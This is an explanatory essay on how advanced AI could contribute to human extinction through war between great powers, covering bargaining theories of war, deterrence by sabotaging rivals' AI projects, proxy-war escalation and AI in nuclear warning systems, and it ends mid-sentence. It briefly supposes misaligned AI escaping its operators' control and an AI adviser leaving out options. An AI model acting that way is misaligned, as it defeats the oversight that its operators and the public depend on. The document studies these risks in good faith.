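# How AI could lead to human extinction through war between great powers

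## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to human extinction through a war between great powers, the states able to fight any other state in the world. Today these are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. In this scenario, the AI systems do what their owners want, but the owners use them to fight one another, and the war or the collapse that follows it kills everyone. Most writing on AI and extinction concerns a different danger, an AI system that escapes human control and acts against people. The war scenario has been studied less, although the fear it rests on, that a world war fought with new weapons could cause human extinction, is about as old as the hydrogen bomb.

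### The chain of steps

Four things have to happen. AI changes the incentives or the conduct of the great powers (A). They go to war with each other (W). They use weapons of mass destruction, which kill very large numbers of people indiscriminately, on one another's populations (K). Nobody survives (E). The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(A, W, K, E) = P(A) × P(W | A) × P(K | A, W) × P(E | A, W, K)

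The vertical bar means "given that", so P(W | A) is the chance of a great-power war if AI has already changed what states want or how they fight.

If A is read loosely, P(A) is close to 1, since several countries already produce autonomous weapons. The later terms reflect the size of the change, which is what matters. P(W | A) has to be stated for a given period, because a war that is unlikely in any one year may be likely over a century. P(K | A, W) is the chance that the fighting spreads beyond ships, bases and satellites. P(E | A, W, K) is the chance that the attacks, or the hunger and disease after them, leave no survivors anywhere. History helps least in estimating this last term, since no war has come close to killing everyone.

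The probability of the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If even the worst war had only a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, the claim could be no more likely than that, even if war were certain. Several fairly likely steps can also be unlikely to all happen. If four steps each have a probability of one half, the probability of all four is one in sixteen. It is just as easy to underestimate the probability by using a historical average for each step, because a war that both sides expect to settle permanently who dominates the world would probably be more likely than most wars to reach cities.

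AI's contribution to the risk is smaller than the product, because great powers could fight such a war without AI. It equals the product minus the probability of extinction by war in a world that never developed advanced AI. AI could add a good deal to the risk by raising only one term. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report on what people might do with AI powerful enough to remake the economy, gives an example. Nuclear weapons with yields in gigatons rather than megatons would probably not increase tensions much, but they would make a war that started for other reasons far more dangerous to humanity.

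Martin divides the route into five steps: AI becomes capable of helping with a particular weapon; someone has both the intent and the practical means to build and deploy it; a war starts; it escalates to extremes; and a catastrophe ends civilisation. The first two steps spell out A for one weapon at a time, which makes them easier to check against evidence. The fifth step falls short of E because people could survive the end of civilisation.

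### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction means the death of every human being. "Existential catastrophe" is a wider term. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilt. A catastrophe that is not existential is an enormous loss from which humanity can recover. A war that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would be by far the worst event in history, but it might not be an existential catastrophe, because the eighty million survivors might be able to rebuild.

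The difference matters because the two outcomes have different evidence and different stakes. Research on how wars start and how leaders choose targets bears on W and K but not on E. The hardest step in the argument is from "billions could die" to "everyone could die", and it needs its own evidence. As for the stakes, Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 article did most to found the academic study of existential risk, classed such risks as pan-generational, meaning that they harm future generations as well as the living. On that view, the last eighty million deaths would be far worse than the same number earlier in the war, because no descendants would come after them.

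Great-power war could also contribute to extinction indirectly. It is a standard example of what Ord calls a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a war might push states to use weapons of mass destruction or to fund new and worse ones. Martin imagines a world war that kills a billion people and leaves almost every country with dangerous bioweapons technology. Humanity would survive that war but would be in a much worse position to avoid extinction afterwards.

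### Whose orders the AI follows

A misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI with broad ability at or above the human level that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it, they have lost control. An operator-aligned AI reliably does what the person or state commanding it wants, good or bad, so it would plan the destruction of a city if ordered to.

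The war scenario assumes that AI is operator-aligned, or close to it. Martin adds a second assumption, that AI advances over years rather than weeks, so that human organisations with dangerous AI tools remain the main actors for a long time. Either assumption could fail, in which case loss of control might well come first. There is also no sharp line between the two dangers. If a general hands decisions to autonomous weapons, outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the weapons killed as ordered, which would be misuse, or departed from their orders, which would be an alignment problem.

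The term "misuse" doesn't fully describe what goes wrong either. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose scheme Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt, distinguish accidents and deliberate misuse from structural risks, which arise when AI changes the wider environment in a harmful way. A great-power war would involve both misuse and structural risk, because somebody would give the order to fire, but nobody may have planned the competition that made the order seem sensible.

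### From the nuclear age to "AI-driven war"

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and a group of other scientists, asked whether people would put an end to the human race or renounce war. The experts the signatories had consulted called the worst results possible but not certain, though "the men who know most are the most gloomy." The closing resolution, however, treats it as certain that any future world war would involve nuclear weapons. In the notation above, the signatories set P(K | W) at 1 and left P(E | W, K) open. The second judgement has held up better than the first, which no later war has tested.

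The academic field that developed after Bostrom's article focused increasingly on AI, mostly on misaligned AI. War returned as a separate category in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, for which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Three of the named scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals, one was deliberate misuse outside war, and the fifth was "War", which later writers call AI-driven war. The median estimate for war was close to those for the other four.

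The definition requires that people caused the catastrophe by deliberate acts, such as using AI-enabled or nuclear weapons, and that it would not have happened without the developments in AI. A nuclear war that would have ended civilisation anyway does not count, even if AI controlled half the weapons. The category covers any existential catastrophe, not only extinction, so a researcher who thought war would lead to permanent ruin with survivors could answer "War" and still disbelieve the claim about extinction.

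### Martin's categories and the 60 Second War

Martin started from that survey and tried to fill in the part that did not concern AI takeover. The resulting report sorts the ways people could cause an existential catastrophe with AI into four categories.

- War covers conflicts that AI causes or makes worse. Martin rates its severity high and its plausibility moderate.
- Totalitarianism covers regimes that use AI to gain lasting control over most of humanity. Severity is moderate to high, plausibility low.
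- Decay covers the slow weakening of society through fragile infrastructure, unrest, misinformation and the spread of cheap weapons. Plausibility is high, but most of these stories lack any clear path to an existential catastrophe.
- Non-anthropocentric disasters are futures that look tolerable and lose something of great value, for instance through the suffering of animals or conscious machines. Martin leaves both ratings as question marks.

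War ranks as the biggest threat overall, because it has precedents and because one can trace how a particular technology could lead to mass death. Martin allows that one kind of decay, mass terrorism with AI-designed weapons, may be a comparable threat.

The report's most extreme war scenario is the "60 Second War". The United States and China compete over Taiwan and AGI, each believing that a lead of a few months could bring absolute dominance. Automated research and factories put new weapons into production almost as fast as engineers can design them, and most of these weapons favour the attacker. Each side begins to doubt that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Both then unveil doomsday weapons as the ultimate deterrent. China invades Taiwan, the United States defends it, and because commanders have delegated so much to AI, nobody can recall the forces once all-out war begins.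 After heavy damage to civilian targets, one side attacks the enemy's population. Pathogens spread around the globe and the biosphere starts to fail.

Even this story ends with survivors, who are left searching for food. Martin gives it 4 out of 10 for plausibility and 9 out of 10 for severity. These scores rank the story against others in the report, so a 4 does not mean a 40% chance, and by the report's own account they rest on first impressions. A standard story of AI takeover would also get about 4 for plausibility. A second war story, in which a false alarm sets off a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, scores 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. It is more plausible but less deadly because it involves weapons that already exist.

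The weak point in the 60 Second War, as Martin points out, is that both powers build and then use scorched-earth weapons that serve no strategic purpose. Building them has a precedent, since the Soviet Union ran a large bioweapons programme of doubtful military value for years. But the story also needs the powers to use them, and there is no precedent for firing such weapons at an enemy whose pathogens or machines would then come back across the border.

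The report ends with eight military technologies that AI could advance, ranked by how soon each might matter. The years appear to run from about 2023, judging by the events the report cites.

| Horizon | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Near term (within 5 years) | Bioweapons; cyberattacks |
| Intermediate (more than 5 years) | Autonomous drones; automated strategic command and control; faster weapons research and development |
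| Long term (10 to 30 years) | Advanced nuclear weapons; nanoweapons, built at the scale of molecules; orbital and other space weapons |

Martin asks nine questions about each technology, including whether AI can automate the research, whether production needs new hardware, whether defences exist, and whether the result could be worse than a nuclear war. Cyberattacks come early but would probably not be more destructive than a nuclear war. Most of the weapons that might be come later, which weakens the case for expecting extinction soon. Bioweapons are the exception, because they come early and could be worse than a nuclear war.

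### A century of research in a decade

The bottom row looks remote only if research keeps its usual pace. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it will speed up. They estimated in early 2025 that each year companies could run a model of a given ability about ten times more cheaply and had about two and a half times as much computing power to run it on. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of fixed ability grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. After that, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

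Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because each discovery in a field tends to take more work than the last and people working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by another ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Their conservative projection has effort growing fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. That is about a thousand times the required increase, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the factor of ten for physical constraints is an assumption, and for weapons the conclusion depends mostly on it.

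They illustrate the speed by replaying the years since 1925 ten times faster. In the replay, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They list destructive technologies that such a decade could bring, including new bioweapons, swarms of tiny armed drones, nuclear arsenals far larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing, which builds products molecule by molecule. All four have counterparts in Martin's table.

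MacAskill and Moorhouse assessed AI's ability to do research in March 2025, so their figures probably understate what later systems can do. On RE-Bench, a set of problems in improving machine-learning programs, the best systems matched human experts when both had up to about four hours. The length of machine-learning task that leading models could generally complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend held, within three to six years AI would be able to automate many cognitive tasks that take an expert up to a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that the problems in RE-Bench are self-contained and well defined, with quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. The best systems of early 2025 still fell short on complex problems over longer periods. All these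 findings concern research on AI itself, which needs computers and little else, so they are weak evidence about fields that need laboratories or test ranges.

Weapons also take time to test and build. Engineers have to test a missile by flying it, factories need machine tools and materials, and some experiments cannot begin until the previous one ends. Martin puts the usual time from concept to the start of mass production at about fifteen years for something like a drone swarm, including the factories to make it. If, purely for illustration, research takes five of those years and testing, tooling and production take the other ten, then making research ten times faster cuts it to six months and the whole programme to ten and a half years.

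MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such bottlenecks exist but offer several replies. Overall progress is an average, so it can be fast even if mathematics and computer science advance quickly and particle physics does not advance at all. Simulations can replace some experiments. With so much thinking available, researchers could plan the remaining experiments far better, and there would be strong reasons to invest in more equipment. The first reply supports the claim about progress in general but not the claim about war, which depends on particular weapons, because new theorems do not give a country more warheads. The other replies are stronger, especially in biology, where simulation is already useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the factory problem to ease over time. Robots would build robots and the plants that make them, and output could double every few years or even months.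 But they expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to build the first capable machines.

Armed forces also have to learn to use what the factories deliver. Crews have to train, officers have to write doctrine, and headquarters have to rehearse, and faster research would speed up very little of this. Autonomous weapons would remove part of the delay, and Martin lists among their advantages that they don't need to be recruited or trained. But political leaders would still have to understand each new weapon and decide what to do about it at normal human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary technical change with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

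## Why competition over AI could lead states to war

Great powers already have many disputes, and AI may add more, but disputes alone do not explain why states go to war. War kills people and destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if both could roughly foresee how it would end, both would do better to agree on those terms without fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. War would then leave the stronger state with 50 on average and the weaker one with 30. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state more than 50 but less than 70.

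Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most of the usual explanations of war fail to show why a state that expected to gain from fighting could not get the same benefits, with smaller losses, by negotiating. He found two convincing answers that hold even for rational leaders. They may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

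Russia and Japan had the first problem before their war of 1904. Japan knew much better than Russia how well the reformed Japanese army would fight. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, so they refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army and because explaining its war plan would have spoiled the plan.

AI could make such mistakes more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The essay points out that satellites can show how large a datacentre is but not which algorithms it runs. Developers who keep their best models for internal use hide even more. A government could therefore underestimate a rival's lead, or exaggerate its own to get better terms.

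### When a declining state would rather fight now

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, it can happen even if both sides know exactly how strong they are and what the other wants. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked. The rising state would like to promise restraint, since it does not want a war while it is still weak. But once it is strong, it will have reason to ask for more, and no court or police force above states can hold it to its word.

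Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, which would let Russia press harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise that it would not, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in making it. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

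A simplified version of Fearon's condition shows what the decision depends on. Let everything in dispute, now and in all later years, be worth 1. The declining state fights now if

(1 − p) − c > (1 − d) + d·V

The left side is the value of war to the declining state. The rival's chance of winning today is p, so the declining state's chance is 1 − p, and c is the cost of the war to the declining state. The right side is the value of peace, assuming the rival concedes everything today but cannot commit to concessions tomorrow. The declining state puts weight d on the future, so today's concession is worth 1 − d. V is the share it expects to keep after the shift, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

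If a state has even odds of winning a war today (p = 0.5) and cares mostly about the future (d = 0.9), war is worth 0.5 − c to it and peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9V.

| What the state expects after the shift | V | War pays if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what is in dispute | 0.5 | No cost is low enough |
| Three tenths of it | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 |
| Subjugation | −0.5 | 0.85 |

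The last row goes beyond Fearon's scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A negative V means the state expects to lose not only the things in dispute but also, for instance, its independence. It would accept a war that left it worse off than losing everything in dispute, because it expects waiting to be worse still. Some people expressed this view during the Cold War as "Better dead than Red".

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that to avoid a war, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting now. The rising state can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force. If power shifts slowly, the two states can keep adjusting the terms, but if it shifts quickly, the rival must be offered more than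 the rising state can credibly promise.

In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction f of the benefits that the states are bargaining over. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers war when s(1 − f) > f, where s is the rise in its rival's chance of winning between one round of bargaining and the next. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, s has to exceed 0.25. A rise of 0.5 in a single round would therefore lead to war, but the same rise spread evenly over ten rounds would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse project a century of research in a decade, which could make war more likely because much more of any shift in power would happen between one round of talks and the next.

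Powell's condition also limits what the theory can explain. Since s cannot exceed 1, a war that destroyed half or more of the benefits would never satisfy it, and a nuclear war between great powers would presumably destroy at least that much. A rational state would start a war it expected to become nuclear only if it thought subjugation was worse than losing everything in dispute, or if it believed the war would destroy little, perhaps because AI had made it possible to disarm the enemy first.

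### What the model leaves out

The condition assumes that the declining state is certain of the shift. The state might instead see a 50% chance that the rival's AI project will bring subjugation and a 50% chance that it will change nothing, leaving the state with its half. The expected V would then be 0 rather than −0.5, and the highest cost at which the state would prefer war would fall from 0.85 to 0.4. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, or close, therefore makes war less likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, but this is the essayist's own judgement.

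The model also treats victory as permanent. Bombing a rival's datacentres would not remove its engineers or knowledge, so the attacker might have to fight again a few years later. The left side of the condition therefore overstates the value of a victory that only delays the rival. A state is also not a single person with one set of interests. Fearon acknowledges that leaders can be irrational and that they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Either could produce a war that the condition rules out.

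The theory also doesn't explain why rising states start wars, since it implies that they should keep the peace while their power grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War. A country with a growing lead in AI might likewise attack if, for instance, it expected its rivals to catch up or to cut off its supply of chips.

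Finally, the declining state in the model can only fight or give in. In practice it could do something in between.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a state could set back a rival's AI project whenever the project threatened to upset the balance of power, it would keep roughly its present share of power while losing much less than it would in a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers during the Cold War.

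Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence threatens other states even if the leading state keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might give the leader a "strategic monopoly", in which even its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they can do so because large datacentres are vulnerable to hackers, disloyal employees and missiles. A government that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the United States and China already deter each other in this way, without any treaty.

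They give an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

1. Espionage against a developer's communications, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, quietly degrading its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that supply them, including the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on datacentres or their power plants.
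5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many datacentres or threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. To keep a conflict from escalating, they want rivals to know in advance what each step of escalation means and how ready the other side is to take it. They recommend building large datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and improving cyberattacks so that governments have an option between a missile strike and doing nothing. They also recommend that states agree not to fortify their datacentres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation.

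A state could try to escape the threat by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and saboteurs would have years to interfere.

### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

Deterrence of this kind fails if a state cannot detect a bid for superintelligence in time. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not a change in the algorithms running inside a datacentre. The danger sign Hendrycks and colleagues stress most is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. They suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, if a spy's report took a month to reach a decision-maker, the project would have made ten months of ordinary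 progress by the time it arrived.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or in workplace messaging software would be enough to spy on most of them. They add that a state which can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, so it need not depend on spies alone. This is a fair reply to doubts about whether a state could learn of a project, but a weaker one to doubts about whether it would interpret the evidence correctly, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers one week and automate research the next. A government could sabotage a harmless project out of nervousness or miss an important one through complacency.

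Sabotage may also not stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they praise some cyberattacks for leaving few signs and looking like ordinary training failures. An attack that looks like a software bug may delay a project, but it does little to deter the next one. A victim that does discover the attack may not know who was responsible or what else the intruder has reached. They warn that when attacks on power grids and water systems are hard to attribute, the risk of escalation between great powers rises. The same risk seems to apply to sabotage of datacentres or the power plants beside them.

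The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect too. A country with a secure second-strike capability can wait, because it can retaliate even after absorbing a nuclear attack, but a country relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. If its cyberattacks fail and it thinks only weeks remain, it has a strong reason to escalate quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. A voluntary pause would fail because neither side could check that the other had stopped. A single government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be easy to spot and would provoke rivals to attack before it was finished. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they want states to use the time to develop inspections. These arguments support the claim that states will end up in such a standoff better than they support the claim that it will be safe.

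The main precedent cited for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It shows that states attack technical projects they fear, and that such attacks don't always lead to war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

### Rivals that states decided not to attack

The early nuclear age offers a closer test. From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. This looks like a situation in which the theory predicts a preventive war, and some people recommended one. Bertrand Russell, who later joined Einstein in signing a manifesto against nuclear war, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan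 Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

In terms of the model, there are several possible reasons why the United States did not attack. War would have brought heavy losses. The country had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army might have overrun Western Europe in response. The United States could also lose its monopoly without being subjugated, since it would still have its own bombs, its allies and the world's largest economy. If it expected to keep at least half of what was in dispute, then in the worked example it would not have gained from war, however small its losses.

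American officials also misjudged the timing. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government can fail to stop a rival because it thinks it has more time, which is a problem for MAIM. In its 1950 strategy review, the Truman administration rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. The model has no term for moral objections unless they are counted as part of c.

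The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over China in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March, less than five years after China's first nuclear test. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not strike, and its premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September. Border talks began in October.

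A Soviet strike might have missed some of China's weapons and would have risked a long war with the most populous country in the world. The United States had also made clear that it would not welcome a strike. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered attacking or was trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If Moscow was bluffing, the episode suggests that threats against a weapons programme can get a rival to negotiate. The threats did not end China's programme, however, and it later built missiles that could reach Moscow.

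Both cases are evidence against the simple claim that a rising rival leads to war. They are less reassuring about a rival that seems close to superintelligence, because neither Washington nor Moscow thought its rival's first few bombs would let that rival dictate terms to the world, and both could expect to deter it afterwards. A government that believed the claims now made about superintelligence might estimate V to be much lower.

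### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Great powers could also end up fighting because each had backed a different side in somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has neglected this route. They break it into four factors and multiply them:

Risk = rate of smaller wars × rate at which great powers join opposite sides × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

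As a hypothetical example, suppose forty smaller wars break out over some period, great powers back opposite sides in a quarter of them, and a fifth of those come close to a direct clash between the great powers. That makes two dangerous crises. If governments defuse 95% of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.1. If they defuse only 90%, it doubles to 0.2, the same increase as if the number of smaller wars had doubled.

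Kempkey and colleagues give several current examples. China has put pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons. At least six outside states have given material support to sides in Sudan's civil war. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946.

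The Cold War is the main evidence against Kempkey and colleagues' argument, as they acknowledge. It produced dozens of proxy wars, but none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high but was managed successfully. The superpowers had channels for talking to each other, hours in which to decide, some distance from the groups they supported, and a shared understanding of where the nuclear red lines lay. As evidence that the danger was real, Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. The commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41.4% of those cases.

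The record of zero also depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. If it was, the Korean War is one example of a smaller war that grew into a great-power war, because American and Chinese troops fought each other there. That war ended in an armistice, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

AI could weaken the old safeguards. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship or aircraft for a target. Fake video could make it harder for governments to find out what had happened in a crisis, and faster weapons would leave them less time to do so. AI could make support for proxies cheaper and easier to deny, which might draw great powers into more conflicts, although deniability can also help them avoid a direct clash. Kempkey and colleagues note that Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and that its confrontation with NATO escalated when it abandoned this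 approach and invaded in 2022.

Smaller wars also serve as testing grounds for military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system, which uses machine vision to search drone footage, was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. Such results encourage other armed forces to spend more on similar weapons. The effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether these weapons favour attack or defence. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured assaults, which suggests that they favour defence.

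Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that escalation through proxies will raise the probability of great-power war. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, which they say may be small. Their assessment assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI. It gives a reason to watch regional wars, but it does not estimate the risk of great-power war directly, so it does not provide a value for P(W | A).

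### How AI could make war less likely

AI makes a rival's progress hard to see, but it could also help inspectors check that progress. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code and commands inside a datacentre and report only whether the operators were complying with an agreement. The system might not have to reveal any of the secrets a human inspector would learn. They describe the idea as speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the system, and either might suspect the other of tampering with it. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI could improve early warning and crisis communication, and that new standards for recording the origin of images and video could help expose fakes.

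Better information would reduce the risk of a war caused by misjudging a rival's strength. But it might increase the risk of preventive war, which in Fearon's model happens between states that know everything about each other. A government that only suspected it was falling behind might become certain of it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* acknowledges that transparency could backfire in this way. Inspections would help most if they verified limits on what each side was building, because the feared shift in power might then never happen.

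The essay also suggests that reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep the treaties they signed. But a leader who is sincere today, or a successor, may still have strong reasons to demand more after the balance of power has shifted. A more ambitious proposal is to build a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others. That would solve the commitment problem if rivals could verify the refusal and be sure that nobody would later train it away. It would also mean giving up full operator alignment, since the AI would disobey some of its government's orders.

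A rising state could also avert an attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength. Fearon notes that the state can gain from this if it removes the motive to attack. European powers followed a similar practice when one of them took territory and they let its rivals make compensating gains. The country leading in AI could share computing power, access to its models or the wealth they produced, but it would have to give the other side something it could not take back once it was ahead.

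### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have taken a first step towards exchanging information. After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews news report, quotes both official statements. The statements match in substance, but the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

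On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

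If an AI system escaped its operators or a cyberattack seemed to come from the other government, an incident channel could stop a mistake from setting off a chain of reprisals, much as direct communication did during the Cold War. The commitment problem is harder to solve, because the announced arrangements provide for talks and alerts but do not commit either country to limit its most advanced AI projects or let the other inspect them. A government that feared its rival was close to superintelligence could use the channel to ask, but it would have few ways to check the answer.

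## AI in nuclear crises

In a nuclear crisis, governments may have very little time to question each other through a communication channel. A missile from a silo takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the target's coast may take less than fifteen minutes. In that time, the country under attack has to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real, brief its leader, get a decision and send it to the launch crews. Software already does some of this work, and a government short of time will want it to do more.

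### From sensor to launch

Warning usually begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Ground radars can confirm the launch some minutes later, when the missiles rise above the horizon. AI could help to tell rockets from wildfires or sunlight on clouds, since it is good at recognising patterns that occur often in its training data. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to train the software on missile tests and simulations, and it may be least reliable when such an attack is really happening.

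Analysts then compare the warning with whatever else they know, such as whether the other side's bombers have left their bases or its submarines have put to sea. AI can sort through this information much faster than people can, but sources that look independent may share a mistake. If three agencies have all relied on the same forged video, a program that counts their reports as separate evidence will assign far too high a probability to what the video shows.

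An AI adviser could help write the summary and the short list of options that the leader hears. People tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and they have less chance to resist it when they have no time to check the answer. The adviser could also do harm by leaving out options, for instance if it listed four ways to retaliate but didn't mention waiting.

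Once the leader decides, the order has to reach the crews. AI could route messages around damaged links and spot intruders in the network, but it could also help intruders. When a link stops working in a crisis, commanders may not know whether it has broken down or an attack has begun. Some of the satellites that would carry American nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, so an enemy that attacked the satellites to weaken those forces could seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

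Delivering a nuclear warhead already takes little human help, because ballistic missiles guide themselves after launch. More autonomy would matter most in weapons that travel for a long time. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, would have to navigate on its own for days. If the crisis ended while the torpedo was under water, its commanders might be unable to recall it.

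### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes the count rose to five. Relations were tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The warning computer rated the alarm as highly reliable, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors that it was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

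Petrov could not have launched anything himself. The General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would also have had to believe the alarm, so the common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. His judgement still mattered, because if he had endorsed the alarm, his superiors would have had only minutes to assess it.

An automated adviser would have had to estimate the chance that the attack was real. Let a be the chance of an American attack that night, s the chance that a real attack would start with so few missiles, and f the chance of a false alarm on any given night. If the satellites never miss a real attack and false alarms normally show only a few missiles, then

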